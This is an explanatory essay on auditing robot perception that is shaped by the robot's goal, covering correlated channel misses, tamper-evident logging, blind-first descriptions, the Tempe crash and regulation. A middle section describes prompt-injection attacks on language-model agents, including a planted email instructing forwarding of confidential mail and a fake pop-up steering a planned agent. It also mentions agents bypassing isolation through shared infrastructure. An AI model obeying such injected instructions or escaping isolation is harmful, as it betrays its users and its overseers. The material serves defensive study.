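If each channel misses 5% of hazards and their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of hazards, or 25 out of 10,000.

Now suppose both channels receive the goal "fetch the mug", and it makes both of them miss the same 2% of hazards, such as steam and spills. Each channel still misses 5% in total, so it must miss another 3% of its own. These come from the remaining 98% of hazards, and if they are independent, both channels miss

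0.02 + 0.98 × (0.03 / 0.98)² ≈ 0.0209

or about 2.1%. That is 209 hazards out of 10,000, some eight times as many, although a separate test of either channel would give the same result as before.

The channels also disagree less often when they share a goal. Exactly one of them reports the hazard in 5.8% of cases, compared with 9.5% when their misses are independent. Someone who took agreement as a sign of reliability would conclude that the system had improved.

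Giving two perception channels the goal can make each one more accurate but the pair less reliable, if both then miss the same hazards. Suppose that without the goal, each channel misses 5% of hazards and the misses are independent. Both channels would then miss 0.25% of hazards. If the goal reduced each channel's miss rate to 3%, but 2% of hazards were missed by both, the joint miss rate would be about eight times higher.

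*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) describes a way to detect faults while a robot is running, using a graph of its perception modules, and calculates an upper limit on how many faulty modules this method can detect. A monitor that relies on disagreement between channels cannot detect the omission when both leave out the steam.

Real channels are rarely fully independent, since they may share a camera or training data. An auditor can measure how much a shared goal adds to this dependence by running both channels on scenes with known hazards, with and without the goal, and comparing how often both miss the same hazard.

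### Scoring perception by its effect on the plan

Ordinary tests of perception often treat a missed plate and a missed pedestrian as equally serious. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes scoring perception errors in driving by their effect on planning. It assumes that the planner chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(s, a)

Here p(s) is the probability that perception gives to each possible state of the world s, and u(s, a) is the value of taking action a in that state. The sum is an inner product, which means that it multiplies matching entries in two lists and adds up the results. If perception's probabilities are wrong by e(s), the planner's comparison between actions a and b changes by

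Σ e(s) × [u(s, a) − u(s, b)]

An error therefore affects the choice only if it involves states where the two actions differ in value.

Suppose reaching behind the kettle has a utility of 10 if there is a mug there and −2 if there isn't, while searching elsewhere has a utility of 4 either way. Reaching is better whenever the probability of a mug is above 0.5. If the correct probability is 0.7 and perception outputs 0.95, the robot still reaches, so the error doesn't reduce expected utility. If perception outputs 0.4, an error of about the same size, the robot searches elsewhere and loses 6.4 − 4 = 2.4 units of expected utility.

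A module can improve on such a metric while getting worse at recording the scene in general. Suppose an update raises the share of mugs it finds from 80% to 95%, but lowers the share of boiling kettles it reports as boiling from 90% to 20%. If the planner's utilities are the same whether or not the kettle is boiling, the score reflects only the improvement with mugs. The missing reports matter when someone asks the robot to move the kettle, or when an investigator wants to know why a person was burnt.

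The score also depends on the developers having included everything that matters in the utilities. For example, steam could damage the robot's gripper as it reaches behind the kettle. If the utilities don't account for that damage, the score won't penalize the perception module for failing to report the steam.

Task success has a similar weakness as a test of perception. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that a robot can reach its goal with a false belief about the world. It might fetch the right mug while wrongly recording that the stove is off. Task failure doesn't always indicate a perception error either, because planners can hallucinate objects on their own, as those in HEAL did.

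Developers can limit these problems by scoring the same scene description under many goals, including ones the robot doesn't currently have, because an error that is harmless when the robot is fetching a mug may be serious when it is wiping the counter. Separately counting the hazards the module reports, whatever the plan, would reveal the problem with the kettle.

### Choosing a design

Goal-guided perception is usually the better choice when the robot needs a small detail and can easily recover from a mistake. For example, a robot that reaches for a missing mug loses a few seconds and detects the error when its gripper closes on nothing. The same design is much riskier when the robot can't undo an action, such as pouring boiling water into an object it may have mislabelled as a mug. The planner should check that an object is present before sending queries that assume it is.

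A goal-free channel is better when its descriptions will serve as a record for people, be shared by planners with different goals, or act as a safety check. The channel will miss some small objects, so a robot that relies on it alone may need to move closer or take more pictures. It is a poor choice when the robot has time for only one short description and the task depends on a single detail.

Many robots could use both goal-free and goal-directed perception. Aissi and colleagues' agent already writes a goal-free description at every step, so saving a copy before the merge would add almost no overhead. However, the same VLM writes that description and answers the goal-directed questions, so the description and answers will share some errors even though the description doesn't depend on the goal. A different model or a depth sensor would provide a more independent check. The goal-free channel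 should also run on a fixed schedule and cover the whole camera frame, because otherwise the planner could still influence its output.

When the two channels disagree, their reports shouldn't always carry equal weight. If the goal-guided channel reports a mug and the goal-free one omits it, the mug may have been too small to include. If the goal-free channel labels the same object a jar, the robot should look again from another angle. The robot should stop if either channel reports a hazard, although it will then also stop for both channels' false alarms. If each channel raises a false alarm in 1% of safe scenes, the robot could stop unnecessarily in up to 2% of them. That may be acceptable for a kitchen robot, but it is dangerous for a car to brake unnecessarily on a motorway.

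## Recording the flow in operation and using it as evidence

Tests on recorded scenes show how a goal can affect a perception module, but they can't show what happened in a particular incident, such as when a robot brought its owner a jar instead of a mug. To find out, an investigator needs a log of what the perception module received, what it returned and what the planner did next.

A log entry should contain enough information for another team to rerun the perception call, including the full camera frame, the crop, the complete prompt with any earlier turns, the model version, and settings such as temperature and detection thresholds. It should also list the planner's choices, including where it pointed the camera and when it made the request. The entry should record the output both as the model produced it and as the planner received it, along with the decision that used it.

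The log should include the goal even if the perception module never received it, because without the goal, nobody can later compare reports made under different goals. It should also include every repeated request and its reply. If the planner queried the module three times and got "mug" only on the third, a log with only the last reply would omit the two earlier reports of no mug.

The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), treats the goal as a standard input to perception. In its formula, perception turns the interaction history and the goal into a "task-conditioned belief" about the world. It also describes agents that record the uncertainty of their beliefs and their provenance, or where the information came from. For an audit, that provenance should include the goal.

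### Keeping the log honest

Images take up a lot of space and may show the inside of someone's home. Saving one 1-megabyte image per second produces 28.8 gigabytes in an eight-hour day. Developers can instead store a **hash** of each image, a short fingerprint computed from the file. At 32 bytes each, the day's hashes take up less than 1 megabyte.

A hash can confirm that an image someone produces later is the original, but nobody can recover the image from it, so a robot that stores only hashes can't support a replay. One compromise is to hash every frame, keep the images for a few days, and keep them longer after an incident. Hashing also does little to hide short instructions, since anyone with the stored hash could hash 20 likely instructions and look for a match.

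Hashes can also reveal later edits. Each entry gets a hash that depends on the one before:

h_n = H(h_{n−1}, entry_n)

Changing one old entry changes every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so another organisation should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash.

The program that writes the log should run where neither the planner nor the perception module can alter it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the model in an agent as untrusted and enforce security outside it. One of its examples is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure. The paper also recommends "complete mediation", in which every request passes through a monitor. Here, the planner would be unable to query perception without creating a log entry.

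### One entry from the mug-fetching robot

This invented entry covers one request to the perception module:

| Field | Entry 4181 |
|---|---|
| Time | Request at 14:03:07.2, reply at 14:03:08.9 |
| Current goal and plan | "Fetch the mug"; step 3, search the counter |
| Full camera frame | Frame 88213, with its hash |
| View | Planner aimed the camera at the counter and cropped the frame to the area around the kettle |
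| Complete prompt | Standard system message, the crop, then "List the objects in view. The user wants a mug." No earlier turns |
| Model and settings | Perception model version 2.3; temperature 0; threshold 0.5, lowered to 0.4 for mugs by the fetching task's settings file |
| Object memory | Empty |
| Raw output | Kettle 0.97; object left of kettle: mug 0.47, jar 0.45 |
| List sent to planner | Kettle, mug |
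| Decision | Pick up the object left of the kettle, using the list in this entry |
| Earlier blind description | Entry 4180 |
| Previous entry's hash | Hash of entry 4180 |

An investigator can tell from this entry alone that the lower threshold put "mug" on the list, because at the normal threshold of 0.5 the module would have listed neither a mug nor a jar. The investigator can check this with simple arithmetic, without rerunning the model.

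The entry doesn't show whether the word "mug" in the prompt raised the score to 0.47. To find out, the investigator has to replay the frame with another goal, as in a goal-swap test. The log makes this possible by preserving everything the test has to hold fixed.

### Labels that travel with data

With a log of this kind, the investigator must still work out which outputs the goal could have influenced. Software can do some of this automatically by attaching a label to each piece of data and copying the label to whatever the system derives from that data. Security researchers call this **taint tracking**. Using the labels to allow or block actions is **information-flow control**.

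Developers of language-model agents use these methods against **prompt injection**, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. An early example, *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), keeps untrusted information out of the planning stage. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a more flexible system called FIDES. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward confidential mail to an attacker. A basic version of their method would work as follows:

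1. **Attach.** The user's request gets the label T, for trusted. The email tool labels its results U, for untrusted.
2. **Combine.** Once the model has read both, its output gets the more restrictive label, written T ⊔ U = U.
3. **Check.** Before the agent sends an email, a separate program checks the label. The policy requires T, so the program blocks the action.

The basic version would also block harmless emails after the agent had read anything untrusted. FIDES avoids some of these blocks by storing untrusted results in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading them. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in the AgentDojo benchmark.

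Defences of this kind can lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The agent in that paper can ask a person to endorse untrusted data, which changes the data's label to T. For an email containing ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

### Labelling exposure to the goal

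These defences protect the planner from what perception brings in. An auditor of perception needs labels for the opposite direction. Three are enough for the mug-fetching robot:

- B (blind) means that no goal or plan could have influenced the data.
- W (world) means that one could have done so only by moving the robot or its camera.
- G (goal) means that one could have entered by some other path.

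An output takes whichever of its inputs' labels is furthest down this list. For example, a camera frame labelled W and a prompt labelled G produce an object list labelled G. A safety monitor could accept only descriptions labelled B or W, and the log would record any it rejected.

W is necessary because decisions carry information too. *SPA* (2026) combines the labels of a step's inputs with the label of the circumstances in which the step runs:

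label(step) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(x_n)

Here x₁ to x_n are the inputs, and pc is the label of whatever led the system to take the step. If the planner moves the camera to find a mug, pc is G. Without W as an exception, almost every frame after the robot's first planned movement would get the label G. The exception shouldn't cover crops the planner makes in software.

FIDES doesn't track influence of this kind. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that data doesn't flow directly where it shouldn't, because blocking every influence on the agent's choices would be too restrictive. A perception log that followed the same rule could give a crop the label B even though the planner had selected that crop to look for a mug.

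Isolating the planner doesn't isolate perception either. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. Its planner receives no screenshots and writes a complete plan in advance, including every query to the perception model and a branch for each expected answer. This stops text on the screen from adding new steps, but the queries still carry planning signals, such as a request to find a cookie pop-up. An attacker can exploit such a query with a fake pop-up that sends the agent down the wrong branch.

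The design makes auditing easier, since all the queries are written down before perception receives its first image. It also lowers performance. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

### Why every output gets every label

In ordinary software, a tracker can label each value and follow it through the code. If a program copies a robot's position into one field and its instruction into another, the two fields can keep separate labels. A neural network mixes its inputs in the same calculations, and no line of code shows which inputs affected an output. FIDES therefore gives a model's reply the combined label of everything in the model's input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls separating these flows an open research challenge.

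A G on an object list therefore means only that the goal had a path to that list. Once most of the robot's data carries a G, the label gives little information about any particular report. This problem is known as label creep.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such labels are unnecessary. It studied programs that insert values, such as a user's query or a document, into prompts for a language model, and found that 12% to 14% of the inserted values didn't reach the output.

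It is hard to tell which inputs affected an output. Xu and colleagues prove that an input can decide the output even if it receives little attention, so low attention doesn't justify removing that input's label. *GIF* (2026) instead measures how much small changes to an input shift the output probabilities. According to Xu and colleagues, measures of this type contain the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the word the model chose. If a model is 99% sure of "mug", the factor is 0.01, so the measure may be close to zero even if the goal decided the answer.

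Their own tool learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, then sets its threshold to miss a chosen share of real flows. With a target of 1%, it missed about 1% and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary labels. The miss rate is guaranteed only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. All the calls were text, so a robot company would have to repeat the calibration with its own images and goals, and again if it moved the robot from kitchens to garages.

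A developer can limit how much information about the goal can reach perception instead of removing labels. FIDES records whether a reply is a yes or no, a choice from a fixed list, or free text, and requests to perception can be treated the same way. If the planner can only choose one of four camera views, its choice conveys at most 2 bits, though that could be enough to select a view that leaves out the steam.

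An investigator can also reconstruct influence after the event. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) built NeuroTaint, an auditing tool that works from an agent's logs, and describe it in *Ghost in the Agent*. When a document may have changed a decision without its words appearing in the result, the tool assesses whether the agent would have made the same decision without the document. On the researchers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, 92.1% of the flows it reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. The researchers didn't consider attacks hidden in images. With a complete perception log, an investigator could answer the same question more directly by rerunning the module.

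### Describing the scene before learning the goal

A log can also include a description that the current goal could not have influenced. In a **blind-first record**, the perception module describes the scene before it receives the goal, and the log keeps that description alongside any later revision.

The idea comes from forensic science. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, the FBI wrongly matched a partial fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's Inspector General later found that examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear prints and found features in the blurred one that weren't there.

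*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) proposed a remedy called **linear sequential unmasking**. The examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and writes down its features, with a level of confidence, before receiving the suspect's print. The examiner can make limited changes afterwards but must document them.

For the robot, the procedure has four steps:

1. The perception module receives the frame with a fixed request to list all objects and hazards.
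2. The logging program saves the reply and its hash.
3. Only then does the program release the goal, or a query based on it, to perception.
4. The program saves the second reply as a revision and never overwrites the first.

Suppose entry 4180, the blind description, lists "kettle, steaming" and "ceramic jar, one handle", and entry 4181, the list the planner received, has a kettle and a mug. An investigator can see that the module first called the second object a jar, and that the planner's list omits "steaming".

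This doesn't prove that the goal caused either change. The second request used a smaller crop and a lower threshold, and a second look can change a description anyway. Developers can measure how often that happens by sometimes sending a neutral second request, such as "List the objects again", with the same crop and normal thresholds. If 6% of second looks add a mug when the goal mentions one, but only 1% do after the neutral request, most of those additions depend on something in the goal-guided request. A person can then check a sample to see how many of the added mugs were real.

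The main drawback is an extra call to perception, which delays the robot. To reduce the delay, the robot could make blind descriptions only at fixed intervals and before actions it can't undo. Blind descriptions will also miss some small objects, so a goal-guided revision is often an improvement. A sensible rule might let the goal-guided request add objects freely but require a new picture before it renames an object or removes a hazard from the description.

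A "blind" first description is blind only to the current goal, so camera aim, stored labels and training can still bias it. The inventory of paths must also show that the current goal could not have reached the perception module by another route.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the crash, and its findings show how much investigators can learn from a log of perception and planning.

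The table shortens a timeline from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Apart from the car's planned turn, it covers only the system's response to the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No change |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | No change |
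| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane | At 3.6, slow down for a planned right turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late to steer around; hold back braking for one second |
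| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sound an alert and slow down gradually |

The sensors had detected her in time, but the system failed to predict where she was going, partly because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. After each change, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. The design flaw was visible only in the sequence of log entries, since any one row might have looked like an ordinary mistake. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* similarly adds time to its model of fault detection because perception modules interact over time.

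The planning record explained the last 1.2 seconds. Uber had programmed the system to hold back emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and the car travelled about 19 metres in that second. The plan also showed that the car was slowing for its turn when its speed fell from 44.6 to 43.8 miles per hour before the system recognised an emergency. Without the plan, that drop could look like a reaction to the pedestrian.

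Perception alone does not explain the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

### How far the Tempe records can be trusted

Most of the evidence about perception came from Uber. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, states that Uber supplied a summary of the data and, on request, a playback of the sensor information. Investigators compared some of Uber's data with records from Volvo, which had built the car. The two agreed on the car's motion, but Volvo's records did not show how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian.

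Because of a communication delay, investigators also couldn't tell from the log whether the final slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. The written account needs checking against the data too, because the text of the supporting document gives the system's first classification of the pedestrian as "other", while the table in the same document starts with "vehicle", from the radar.

Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software, which is possible only if the raw data has been kept. The company said the new version classified the pedestrian correctly and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

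None of this shows whether Uber's planner influenced its perception. In the NTSB's documents, "goal" refers to the system's guess about where a detected object was heading, not to the car's own goal. The planned path did affect which objects the system treated as hazards, because the system ignored unknown stationary objects unless they were in the car's way. That is a reasonable use of a planning signal after classification. The published timeline doesn't list what the classifier received, so it can't confirm or rule out an earlier influence. Investigators could have tested for one by replaying the sensor data with a different planned route.

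### What safety standards require

The main functional safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, covers two related problems. **Freedom from interference** means that a failure in one part can't spread to another and violate a safety requirement. **Dependent failures** are failures A and B for which

P(A and B) ≠ P(A) × P(B)

They include failures that spread from one part to another and failures with a common cause.

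A goal that reaches perception usually wouldn't count as interference in this sense. For software, the standard covers faults such as corrupted memory, blocked execution and lost or altered messages. If a planner sends perception the message "The user wants a mug" and it arrives intact, none of these faults has occurred.

Dependent failure analysis fits better because the standard lists shared information inputs among the things that can couple two parts, and a goal sent to two perception channels is a shared input. An engineer could therefore record the goal as a possible common cause and measure how often both channels miss the same hazard. In the earlier example, where each channel missed 5% of hazards and both missed the same 2% because of the goal, the goal would account for 40% of each channel's misses.

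A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the intended design isn't good enough. A perception module that leaves out steam because someone asked for a mug would fit that description. But neither standard appears to require testing whether goal or planning signals change what perception reports. Engineers can include the question in their analysis, but they could also comply without considering it.

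### What the law requires

Under the general logging duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus, a law that entered into force on 27 July. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain uses in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A household robot isn't automatically high-risk, so its maker may have no duty under Article 12.

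Article 12 doesn't mention goals, queries or planner-chosen views. It comes closest in its rules for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Logs from these systems must identify the database the system searched, which amounts to a record of whom it was looking for. They must also include the input data that led to a match, but needn't include the data that didn't. An investigator with only the matches couldn't tell how the choice of database had affected the results.

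Cars are mostly outside these provisions, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle legislation. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a recorder for events such as switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, and starting an emergency manoeuvre. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles contain a similar list. These records can show whether the system or a person was driving, but not how the system classified a pedestrian.

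California's vehicle code goes further in one respect by requiring autonomous vehicles to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision and preserve it for three years. Investigators could use that data to replay the scene, although the provision doesn't mention the route or any queries sent to perception. The US federal road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but its reporting rule doesn't require them to keep perception logs.

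As of October 2026, none of these rules requires a company to record which goal or planning signals its perception module received, or to test whether those signals changed the module's output.

Companies may still have a practical reason to keep such records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it fails to, they must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. If the robot's owner sued over a burn, a blind description that mentioned steam could help show what the robot had detected before it reached for the jar.
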